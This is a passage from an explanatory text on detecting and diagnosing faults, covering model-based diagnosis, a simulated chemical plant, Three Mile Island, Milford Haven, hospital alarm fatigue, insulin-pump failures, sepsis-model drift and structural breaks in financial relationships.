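The table covers one fault at a time, but a method Raymond Reiter published in 1987 also covers combinations of faults. It starts from a description of how the system behaves if every component is healthy. When observations contradict that description, at least one of the components behind the contradiction must be faulty. As *Local Diagnosis* explains, Reiter called a group of components that cannot all be healthy a *conflict set*. A *diagnosis* is a set of components that includes at least one member of every conflict set and would no longer do so if any component were removed. *DynamicHS* (2020) credits the idea of conflicts to both Reiter and de Kleer and Williams, who also published in 1987.

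With the outflow meter reading 80, the tank has two contradictions:

- The balance residual implies that the inflow meter, outflow meter, level sensor and tank cannot all be healthy.
- The outlet residual implies the same of the outflow meter, level sensor and outlet.

Four diagnoses explain both: a faulty outflow meter, a faulty level sensor, a blocked outlet together with a faulty inflow meter, and a blocked outlet together with a leaking tank.

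The table ruled out the level sensor only because it represented a sensor fault as a constant error. A sensor stuck at 4 metres would also explain the readings if the real level were 2.56 metres and rising. Reiter's method does not rule out this fault, because it does not treat a passed check as proof that the components are healthy.

Waiting half an hour can settle the question. If the level is really rising, the outflow will climb from 80 to about 84 in that time. If it stays at 80, the inflow meter, outflow meter, tank and outlet cannot all be working correctly, which gives a third conflict set. The outflow meter is then the only component in all three sets, and the alternative explanations are five pairs of faults. If each component independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that only the outflow meter is faulty is about 95%.

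A component missing from the description cannot appear in a diagnosis, which is why Livingstone missed the stalled executive on Deep Space 1. Finding diagnoses can also be slow because each check for a contradiction may require a logical proof.

### Results on a simulated chemical plant

Engineers often compare detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. The usual data set has 52 variables, including 11 that the controllers adjust, recorded every three minutes. Its 20 standard faults include sudden changes in feed or cooling water, random variations, sticking valves and a slow drift in the reaction.

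*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors trained on fault-free data. Each detector raises an alarm when a reading or a prediction error is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. The table gives the percentage of samples each detector classified correctly for five of the faults.

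| Fault | Limits on each sensor | Principal components | Autoencoder | Regressions | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling water temperature | 87 | 85 | 86 | 99.7 | 99 |
| 5: condenser cooling water temperature | 41 | 16 | 66 | 99.7 | 29 |
| 10: temperature of feed C | 49 | 19 | 19 | 66 | 21 |
| 13: drift in the reaction | 83 | 79 | 80 | 93 | 95 |
| 19: undisclosed | 42 | 9 | 10 | 69 | 23 |

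The regression method uses a linear formula to predict each variable from all the others. This is similar to the tank's residuals, except that the method learns its formulas from data. It did at least as well as the LSTM, a neural network for sequences, on 12 of the 17 faults tested. Its accuracy was below 70% on five faults, although the abstract gives the method's detection rates as 80% to 100%.

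Accuracy combines normal and faulty samples, so it does not show how often a detector raises false alarms. The paper also gives no detection delays, and a detection rate, the share of faulty samples that a detector flags, is a poor guide to delay. In the standard test, a fault begins after 8 hours and lasts for the remaining 40. A detector that flags 99% of faulty samples could still be 24 minutes late, while one that flags 70% could be 12 hours late, or could raise the alarm at once and then drop it repeatedly.

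The comparison leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15, as many studies do. Faults 3 and 9 change the temperature of one feed, and fault 15 is a sticking condenser valve. According to *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021), which follows earlier studies, these faults produce no observable change in the average or spread of the data. Leaving them out makes a detector's average performance look better.

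*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, includes all 20 faults. It measures how reliably a network scores faulty periods higher than normal ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network averaged 0.77 overall and 0.82 without the three difficult faults, on which it scored between 0.50 and 0.54. It also scored only 0.52 on fault 4, which the regressions detected almost perfectly. This is probably because the network subtracts each period's average from the data, which removes much of a lasting shift.

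*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. A detector based on principal components, which assumes linear relationships, failed on simulations that included faults 3, 4 and 9, but methods that allowed for nonlinear relationships did better.

In the comparison paper, a network that reads sequences in both directions was trained on labelled examples of every fault and identified the type of fault with 99% accuracy. This result makes identifying a fault look easier than detecting one, but real pilot plants typically lack such labelled examples, according to the paper.

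The graph network is a possible alternative because it learns how strongly each sensor depends on the others. Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested many researchers' assumption that these links reveal causes by comparing them with 22 known physical connections in the plant. At most two of the network's 30 strongest links matched, compared with six for simple correlation, so a network can detect a fault well without providing a usable causal graph. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports that its method, which includes a separate step for learning causal structure, did produce a graph consistent with the plant's mechanisms.

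### How feedback hides a fault

In fault 4, the temperature of the reactor's incoming cooling water changes. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes how the controller compensates by moving the cooling valve. This keeps the reactor's temperature close to normal, so a detector that monitors only that temperature may miss the fault. When the comparison paper broke down one alarm for fault 4 by variable, the cooling water flow, which the controller sets, contributed far more than any other variable.

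A controller might hold the level in a tank at 4 metres by adjusting an outlet valve that is normally half open. If dirt blocks 10% of the outlet, the controller opens the valve to 56% and the level returns to normal. The fault is still visible in the relation between the valve's opening and the flow, because a valve 56% open should pass 111 litres per minute at that level but passes only 100.

Compensation also reduces the controller's ability to correct further faults. Once dirt blocks half the outlet, the valve is fully open, and any further blockage will make the level rise. The level looks normal until the valve can open no further, so an agent should monitor its own control actions as well as their results.

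If operators often change a plant's output, a detector with one narrow range of normal readings raises false alarms, while a range wide enough for every setting hides moderate faults. Ammar Khodja and colleagues propose a separate range for each operating condition, but they have so far tested only the detection network, and only at fixed conditions.

### Choosing a response

*Fault-tolerant control* keeps a plant within safe limits after something has failed. The least disruptive response is to reconfigure the controller. If the tank's outflow meter fails, the controller can calculate the outflow from the level and keep the plant at full output. This barely affects operation at first, but it requires a correct diagnosis and leaves less redundancy. Without the outflow meter, only one residual remains, the level-only one, which can still reveal a leak but cannot distinguish it from a faulty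 level sensor.

If the diagnosis is uncertain, the controller can move to an operating point that is safe under every remaining explanation. When the cause may be either a blocked outlet or a faulty level sensor, halving the inflow is safe in both cases and also shows which one is the cause. The plant loses half its output but gains time for the diagnosis. If the outlet is completely closed and the full inflow would overflow the tank in 20 minutes, half the inflow would take 40, so a 30-minute diagnosis would finish before the overflow only at the lower rate.

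The plant should shut down if it has no safe operating point or cannot reach one in time. Process Engineering's *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* puts the cost of unplanned downtime at up to hundreds of thousands of pounds. If a shutdown costs £200,000 and would prevent an accident costing £100 million, the shutdown is worth its cost when the accident's probability exceeds 0.2%. A shutdown also depends on working equipment. The Tennessee Eastman process, for example, is unstable without its controllers, so switching them off is not a safe fallback.

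### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but did not close when the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a lamp in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve had closed and did not heed other indications. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes.

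The plant's emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators turned it off, not realising they were losing coolant, according to Physics Today. The core overheated and suffered extensive damage.

The operators' causal assumption was that a command to close the valve would close it. The lamp gave no evidence about this, because it looked the same whether the valve closed or stuck open. Suppose such a valve sticks open once in 50 attempts to close it. After the operators check the lamp, the probability that the valve is open is still 2%. If another reading is 20 times as likely when the valve is open as when it is closed, that reading raises the probability to 29%, which would easily justify closing the backup valve in the same line.

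The President's Commission reports that the same valve had stuck open a year earlier and that the plant had installed the lamp in response. A sensor on the valve, or a flow measurement downstream, would have given independent evidence of whether it had closed. Other investigations blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but argued that this explanation did not address the fundamental causes. It also found that the operators' training had left them unprepared.

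### Milford Haven: too many alarms to read

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 also involved a misleading valve indication. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The control screens did not give operators the overview they needed, and hundreds of alarms sounded in the last minutes before the explosion. HSE also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

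An *alarm flood* is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The main references on alarm rates are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a British guide. The limits in the table come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which bases them on these two documents.

| Measure, per operator where relevant | Target | Poor |
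|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The target is one alarm in ten minutes because an operator needs that time to assess a problem, act and see the result. A flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it falls below five in ten minutes. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

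According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator can manage ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. The magazine also says that floods of hundreds of alarms per ten minutes are common and last for hours. At 200 alarms in ten minutes, an operator has three seconds for each. The backlog grows, as it did for Waymo's remote staff during the blackout.

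Because one fault can set off many alarms, a plant could group them by cause. If the tank's pump fails, the inflow, level and outflow all fall, and the operator needs to see the pump failure first. The IChemE Safety Centre says it is a common mistake to show causes and effects at similar priority. It also suggests replaying past alarms to estimate the effect of a new scheme. This can show how many alarms the scheme would have removed, but not whether operators would have found the cause sooner.

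The guidance includes no controlled test of grouping alarms, so the main argument for grouping is that human attention is limited. Removing alarms risks leaving operators less aware of the plant's condition. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) reports that companies trying to cut alarms, sometimes by a factor of ten, struggle to avoid this.

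Grouping alarms can also hide a second fault. Suppose the pump has failed and the level has dropped to 3.61 metres. The outlet should then pass 95 litres per minute. If the meter reads 80, the pump failure does not explain the whole drop in outflow, and the display should show the outflow alarm separately. A grouping system has to predict the size of each effect as well as list which alarms tend to occur together. Predicting those sizes requires a model of the plant's physical connections, which the graph network's learned links did not provide.

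## Medicine: bedside alarms, insulin pumps and ageing clinical models

A bedside monitor in intensive care compares a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen with preset limits, and sounds an alarm within seconds if a reading crosses one. As in the refinery, a person has to work out the cause. An automated insulin pump has hours to detect a fault, but it acts on its own in the meantime. A model that predicts which patients will become seriously ill may become less accurate over months. Its predictions also change how doctors treat those patients, which changes the data needed to detect its errors.

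### 187 alarms per bed per day

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

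Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 audible heart-rhythm alarms. They examined all seven available ECG leads, which are different views of the heart's electrical activity, along with blood pressure and pulse signals. If the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but the blood pressure kept pulsing, the alarm was false. When two researchers judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

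| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Heart has stopped (asystole) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Slow ventricular rhythm | 1,260 | 97% |

Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were false too.

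That patient's heartbeats gave a weak signal in six leads and an adequate one in the seventh, which the monitor's algorithm did not use. A heartbeat was visible in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms, so the monitor usually had the data to reject the alarm. Counting weaker signals as heartbeats would also reduce false alarms. But under the American standard, monitors should ignore signals below 0.15 millivolts, because the heart's upper chambers can go on producing small signals after the lower ones have stopped pumping. Manufacturers often set the threshold higher, for example at 0.5 millivolts.

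Many correct alarms were no more useful than false ones. One patient's persistently irregular heartbeat averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, so the monitor raised 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay, all for a condition the staff already knew about.

Waiting before sounding an alarm would prevent alarms for brief events, but the wait has to be short. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each attack. Only 12 of these attacks lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening. A ten-second delay would have prevented 85% of the true alarms and still left time to act. Drew and colleagues reviewed only alarms, so their figures do not show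 how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### Do false alarms slow the response?

People with *alarm fatigue* respond less to alarms because they hear many that are false or need no action. Drew and colleagues describe a death, publicised in 2010, that followed several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

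In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues noted that people in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore alarms that are often false, or to respond more slowly, but that there was little evidence of this alarm fatigue from hospitals. Bonafide's group later filmed 551 hours of care at a children's hospital, a study summarised in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, reported that only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. If each check took one minute, a nurse who checked every alarm would spend nearly four hours checking for each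 alarm that needed action.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses in the same study responded faster to alarms for lethal rhythms, and also when they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. The second finding fits the idea that people adjust to how often alarms are right, but nurses may just watch a patient more closely after a real emergency.

More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on the type of alarm. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. Based on the study's estimates, 60 more alarms an hour would add about half a second to the high-severity time and 12 seconds to the low-severity time. Staff apparently keep responding quickly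 to the most serious alarms by letting the others wait longer. Confirming an alarm is easier than checking the patient, because staff can silence some alarms from a central desk.

Several hospitals have cut the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% led to 43% fewer alarms that needed no action, without harm to patients. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes on the ward may have contributed.

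The evidence that hospitals can reduce alarms is stronger than the evidence that patients get help sooner as a result. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses investigated and acted on 39% of alarms before training and 47% after it, still silencing, delaying or ignoring more than half. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, concluded that new default settings and a standard training session were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in an intensive-care unit. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports better response times after nurses received a reminder tool, but this too was a before-and-after comparison.

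### A pump that cannot tell whether insulin arrives

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body to keep their blood glucose down. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it through an *infusion set*, a thin tube that ends under the skin. A simplified version of the controller's prediction is

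future glucose = present glucose + expected rise from food − (active insulin × effect per unit).

Active insulin is the part of earlier doses that has not yet taken effect. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, two units of insulin are active, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. With no food, the controller expects glucose to fall to 100 over the next few hours. If it rises to 220 instead, the residual is +120.

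| Possible cause | What more insulin would do | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or leaking infusion set | Little, because most of it never reaches the blood | Replace the set |
| Meal the user did not announce | Lower glucose, or lower it too far if earlier doses are still working | Dose for the meal, allowing for active insulin |
| Illness that weakens insulin's effect | Lower glucose, but less than usual | Increase the dose cautiously and keep checking |

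The controller works on the causal assumption that insulin leaving the pump reaches the blood. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that if the pump keeps running while detached from the body, the algorithm counts the insulin as delivered. A blocked or leaking set could cause the same error. For example, if five units have leaked away, the controller still predicts that they will lower glucose by 200 mg/dL. It may then give too little insulin, even after the user has replaced the set.

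Insulin pumps can measure the pressure in the tube, but many faults do not trigger the pressure alarm, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. Users normally change the infusion set every three days as a precaution, although some sets fail sooner and others would last longer. A detector needs to distinguish a failed set from a meal or an illness, but it doesn't have to identify the exact fault, because a kinked tube, a leak and a dislodged needle all require a new set.

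### Detecting a failed infusion set

Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, developed a detector that looks for high glucose despite high insulin. It raises an alarm when three conditions hold together:

1. **Glucose has been high for this patient.** The detector subtracts the average of the last 24 hours from the average of the last hour and adds up the differences over time. The sum returns to zero when the hourly average falls below the daily one. An hourly average 10 mg/dL above the daily one reaches the limit in ten minutes.
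2. **Insulin should be high too.** The estimated insulin in the blood over the last hour is more than 40% above its 24-hour average.
3. **Glucose is still rising,** by more than 0.3 mg/dL a minute.

The first condition works much like a CUSUM, except that its reference moves with the patient's recent average. The second relies on a model in which a dose's effect on blood insulin peaks after about 50 minutes.

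Howsmon and colleagues tuned the detector on one set of patients and tested it on two others. It detected 71–73% of failures in each of the three groups and raised a little under 0.3 false alarms a day. The median delay was 210–280 minutes, by which time glucose was typically 264–300 mg/dL. In the first test group, it detected 11 of 15 failures and raised about 74 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eight signalled a real failure. A simple alarm triggered when glucose reached 305 mg/dL detected the same share of failures but raised more false alarms.

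The delays are approximate because engineers and clinicians estimated afterwards when each set had failed, usually from the last low point in the glucose record. The detection rate also depends on how long a fault lasts. Missed faults lasted 4.9 hours on average, compared with 10.6 hours for detected ones, so the detector might have caught more if staff had not intervened first.

Among patients who recorded their meals, 80% of false alarms came within two hours of eating. Too little insulin for a meal produces the same pattern as a failed infusion set, so information about meals should help the detector tell the two apart. Many of these false alarms may still have been useful, since the median glucose reading during them was 292 mg/dL. When patients received an enzyme that makes insulin act faster, the detection rate fell to 44%, because the detector's model no longer matched the way insulin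 worked.

Most of these data come from patients who set their own doses. In a small test with an automated controller, the detector caught both failures that occurred, but two failures are too few to establish a detection rate. An automated controller's dosing record is evidence of a fault, because the controller raises the dose as glucose climbs, just as the tank's controller opened its valve wider to compensate for a blockage.

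Commercial systems differ in how they work, and users have to learn when to revert from automated delivery. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* describes CARES, a framework for teaching closed-loop therapy that includes this skill. Returning to preset doses is sensible if the glucose sensor fails, but it doesn't help if the infusion set is blocked, because the preset doses go through the same tube. A useful warning should therefore prompt the user both to check the set and to take over the dosing.

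### More sepsis alerts from fewer patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can prevent organ failure. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

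| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. These departures alone can explain part of the increase in the share. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rise from 14% to 21% required 410 more alerts a day, which departures cannot explain.

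Those alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study shows that workload rose but not whether the model became less accurate. They also note that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert could prompt an unsuitable response in a patient with COVID-19.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. The nurses noticed the problem from their workload, which the hospital could have tracked automatically. A count of alerts is available the same day, whereas accuracy can't be checked until patients' outcomes are known. But a rise in the count could mean either that patients are sicker or that the model is failing.

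A clinical model's accuracy is hard to judge even under normal conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 evaluation of 31,951 hospital stays, found sepsis in 3.3% of them. The model detected 62% of these cases and gave six false alerts for every true one. There are therefore few real cases for checking the model's accuracy, and the share of alerts that are true would change if sepsis became more or less common among arriving patients, even if the model stayed the same.

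### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

Outcomes create a further problem if staff act on the alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. This does not prove that the alerts saved lives, but if they did, some patients stayed well because the model had correctly identified them as at risk.

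Suppose a model assigns a 40% risk of septic shock to 100 patients and a 2% risk to another 900, and both figures are exactly right if nobody gets extra treatment. The model flags the first group. Doctors then treat 80 of those 100 patients and prevent three out of four cases among them.

| | No extra treatment | 80 flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 16 |
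| Cases among 900 other patients | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flagged patients who have a case | 40% | 16% |
| Share of all cases that the model flagged | 69% | 47% |

The model is as accurate as before, but both measures have fallen. If doctors came to trust it gradually, the decline would look like drift. Retraining the model on these outcomes could harm patients, because it would learn that such patients have a 16% risk and might stop flagging them. Doctors might then stop giving the treatment that had kept the risk low.

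### Monitoring untreated patients

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose using only patients who did not receive the extra treatment, and comparing those with the same predicted risk. In the example, 20 flagged patients went untreated and 8 of them had septic shock, matching the predicted 40%. Comparing patients at equal risk is essential because treatment had removed most high-risk patients from the untreated group. Among all 920 untreated patients, the model therefore flagged only 8 of 26 cases, or 31%.

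The method is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is *conditional exchangeability*, which means that among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This fails if doctors decide whom to treat using information that the model lacks. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients look ill and have a 60% risk, while the others look well and have a 20% risk. If doctors treat everyone who looks ill and 30 of the others, the 20 untreated patients will have 4 cases, a rate of 20%, although the model's 40% is still right for the group as a whole. If doctors had recorded how each patient looked, the monitor could compare patients matched on both score and appearance.

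The alternative assumption, *time-constant selection bias*, allows doctors to use unrecorded information as long as its effect stays the same. For every score *q*,

true rate at *q* − rate among untreated patients at *q* = *h*(*q*),

where *h*(*q*) does not change over time. Here *h* is 20 percentage points. If the untreated rate rises from 20% to 30%, the true rate must have risen from 40% to 50%. But if doctors stop considering how patients look and treat 80 of the 100 at random, the untreated rate jumps to 40% with no change in the patients or the model.

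Feng and colleagues' detector is a version of the CUSUM. For each untreated patient, it subtracts the expected risk from the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the risk is 40%, the error is 0.6 when the event happens and -0.4 when it does not. The detector weights these errors by the patient's score and other recorded factors, and accumulates them in both directions. To set the alarm limit, it simulates many histories in which nothing has changed, using the scores of the observed patients, so the limit adjusts when the mix of untreated patients changes. In simulations, the false alarm rate was close to the 10% target once the initial data set was large enough, but exceeded it when the data set was small.

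If doctors trust the model too much, the detector can end up without the patients it needs. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the change was concentrated in high-risk patients, detection took much longer than when doctors ignored the model. Trust made little difference when the change also affected low-risk patients. The shop that ordered the cheapest stock had a similar problem, because its best action revealed little about demand. Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding the model's recommendation for some patients, where ethical, as one way to collect better data.

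The researchers also applied the detector to past records of 2,434 patients at risk of nausea after surgery. It raised an alarm in late 2020 about a model trained on data up to May 2019, and the chart suggested that the change began around May that year. The hospital had altered how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm could not distinguish between these causes. It also depended on the researchers' assumption of conditional exchangeability and on a limit that allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

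Retraining the model every ten patients prevented further alarms, but monitoring of that version began only in October 2020, so the two results are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues used separate patients for retraining and monitoring because their method requires the two to be independent. In simulations, retraining also delayed alarms after a real change. When the change was small, retraining often corrected the model before the detector had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

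### What the US regulator expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2021, it and Health Canada published principles of good machine-learning practice. Feng and colleagues, four of whom worked at the FDA, point out that these principles include monitoring models in real use.

For updates, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer seek approval for changes before making them. The agency recommends that a plan describe:

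- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each one. The agency issued initial guidance in December 2024 and the final version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

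A plan of this kind could cover regular retraining of a sepsis model. Its methods would need to specify how the manufacturer will handle data from patients treated after an alert. Otherwise, an approved update could train the model on data that labels the patients it helped as never having been at risk.

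## Finance: broken market relationships and trading halts

The people and programs that try to predict market prices also produce them by trading, so acting on almost any relationship in a financial market can change it. Unlike the flow through a pipe, which stays the same when an engineer writes a formula for it, a pattern in share prices tends to shrink once enough traders exploit it. Sepsis models have a similar problem, because doctors who act on a model's alerts change the data that would test it.

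In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) tracked the returns of a simple strategy over 13 years. Each day it buys the US shares that did worst the day before and *sells short* those that did best, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Before trading costs, its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. They attribute the decline to growing competition, better trading technology and calmer share prices, among other causes.

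### The Lucas critique

Market participants respond to policy as well as to one another. By the early 1970s, economic models fitted to past data implied that a government could get permanently higher output by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such models could not support this conclusion, however well they fitted the data.

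In his example, a firm sees the price of its own product rise. If customers want more of the product, the firm should produce more, but if all prices are rising together, it has no reason to. The firm can't tell which it is, so it compares the rise with the inflation it expected and treats part of the surprise as real demand. In a simplified form,

output relative to trend = *s* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

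Let *s* be 0.5 and let inflation average 2% for many years, so that firms expect 2%. An economist who plots output against inflation will find that the formula "output = 0.5 × inflation − 1" fits perfectly. The government then raises average inflation to 6%, and firms come to expect 6%.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Formula's forecast of output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | −1% | −1% |
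| 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 4% | +1% | +1% |
| 6% | 6% | +2% | 0% |
| 6% | 4% | +1% | −1% |

The predicted 2% gain in output does not occur, and a year of 4% inflation, which used to raise output, now lowers it. Firms still respond to surprise inflation as they did before, but the formula fails because it leaves out expected inflation, which the policy changed.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, *s* depends on the share of price variation that comes from individual products. If that share is half, firms treat half of any surprise as real demand. If policy becomes so erratic that the variance of general inflation triples, the share falls to a quarter and *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

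Lucas also estimated how large such errors might be for a tax credit on investment. The standard method assumed that firms expected the credit to last. If they instead expect it to last one year and return about five years later, they have a strong reason to buy machines while it is available, and the effect is about 4.5 times the standard estimate. If the credit comes and goes more often, the effect is about seven times the standard estimate. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to reduce them somewhat.

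Forecasters routinely shifted an equation's constant when its recent errors all had the same sign, and this worked well a few months ahead. But Lucas argued that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. His argument is theoretical, and economists have disputed how much it matters in practice. Some Keynesians, for example, attributed the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s to other causes.

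The same problem arises when designers test a trading agent's strategy on old prices. Those prices formed without the agent's orders, so the test leaves out how other traders will respond to the agent's orders.

### Finding the date of a break

Economists call a lasting change in such a relationship a *structural break*. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, writes the simplest case as two regressions:

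*y*ₜ = *β*₁*x*ₜ + *e*ₜ up to date *T*, and *y*ₜ = *β*₂*x*ₜ + *e*ₜ after it.

Here *y* might be a share's return, *x* the market's return and *e* the error. Gregory Chow's test of 1960 applies when the analyst knows *T* in advance, for instance because a central bank changed its policy that day. It compares the squared errors of one regression fitted to all the data, *R*, with those of two regressions fitted separately, *R*₁ and *R*₂:

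*F* = [(*R* − *R*₁ − *R*₂) / *k*] / [(*R*₁ + *R*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)],

where *n* is the number of observations and *k* the number of coefficients in each regression. With 60 months of data, two coefficients, *R* = 120 and *R*₁ + *R*₂ = 100, *F* is 5.6. Without a break, *F* would exceed about 3.2 only 5% of the time, so the test reports a break.

An analyst who doesn't know the date of a suspected break can calculate *F* for every possible date and take the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the threshold has to rise, in this case to about 5.9. An *F* of 5.6, which would have been sufficient evidence if the date had been known in advance, is then too low. The test may also respond to slow drift, so a positive result does not prove that anything happened on one particular day.

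*Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an algorithm for locating several breaks. It chooses the dates that minimise the total squared error across the segments between them. Fitting every combination of dates would be slow, because there are about 166 million ways to place three breaks in 1,000 days of data. But those days contain only about 500,000 possible segments, so the algorithm uses the errors of individual segments to find the best combination.

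These methods date old breaks better than recent ones, because they need enough data on both sides of the break. Analysts commonly exclude the first and last 15% of the sample as possible break dates, which in 60 months of data rules out any break less than nine months old. A strategy that used to gain 1% a month and now loses 1% would lose about 9% before the right date could be tested. Dating a past break helps an agent decide which data to keep, but to stop trading in time it needs a sequential detector such as the CUSUM.

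Hansen points out that a break in the variance of the errors can change the range around a forecast without changing the forecast itself. An agent that misses such a break may predict returns correctly on average while holding positions twice as risky as it intends.

### Regimes that come and go

A structural-break test treats each new period as something that has not happened before. James Hamilton's regime-switching model of 1989 instead lets a process move back and forth between a few recurring states:

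*y*ₜ = *μ*(*s*ₜ) + *σ*(*s*ₜ) × *ε*ₜ.

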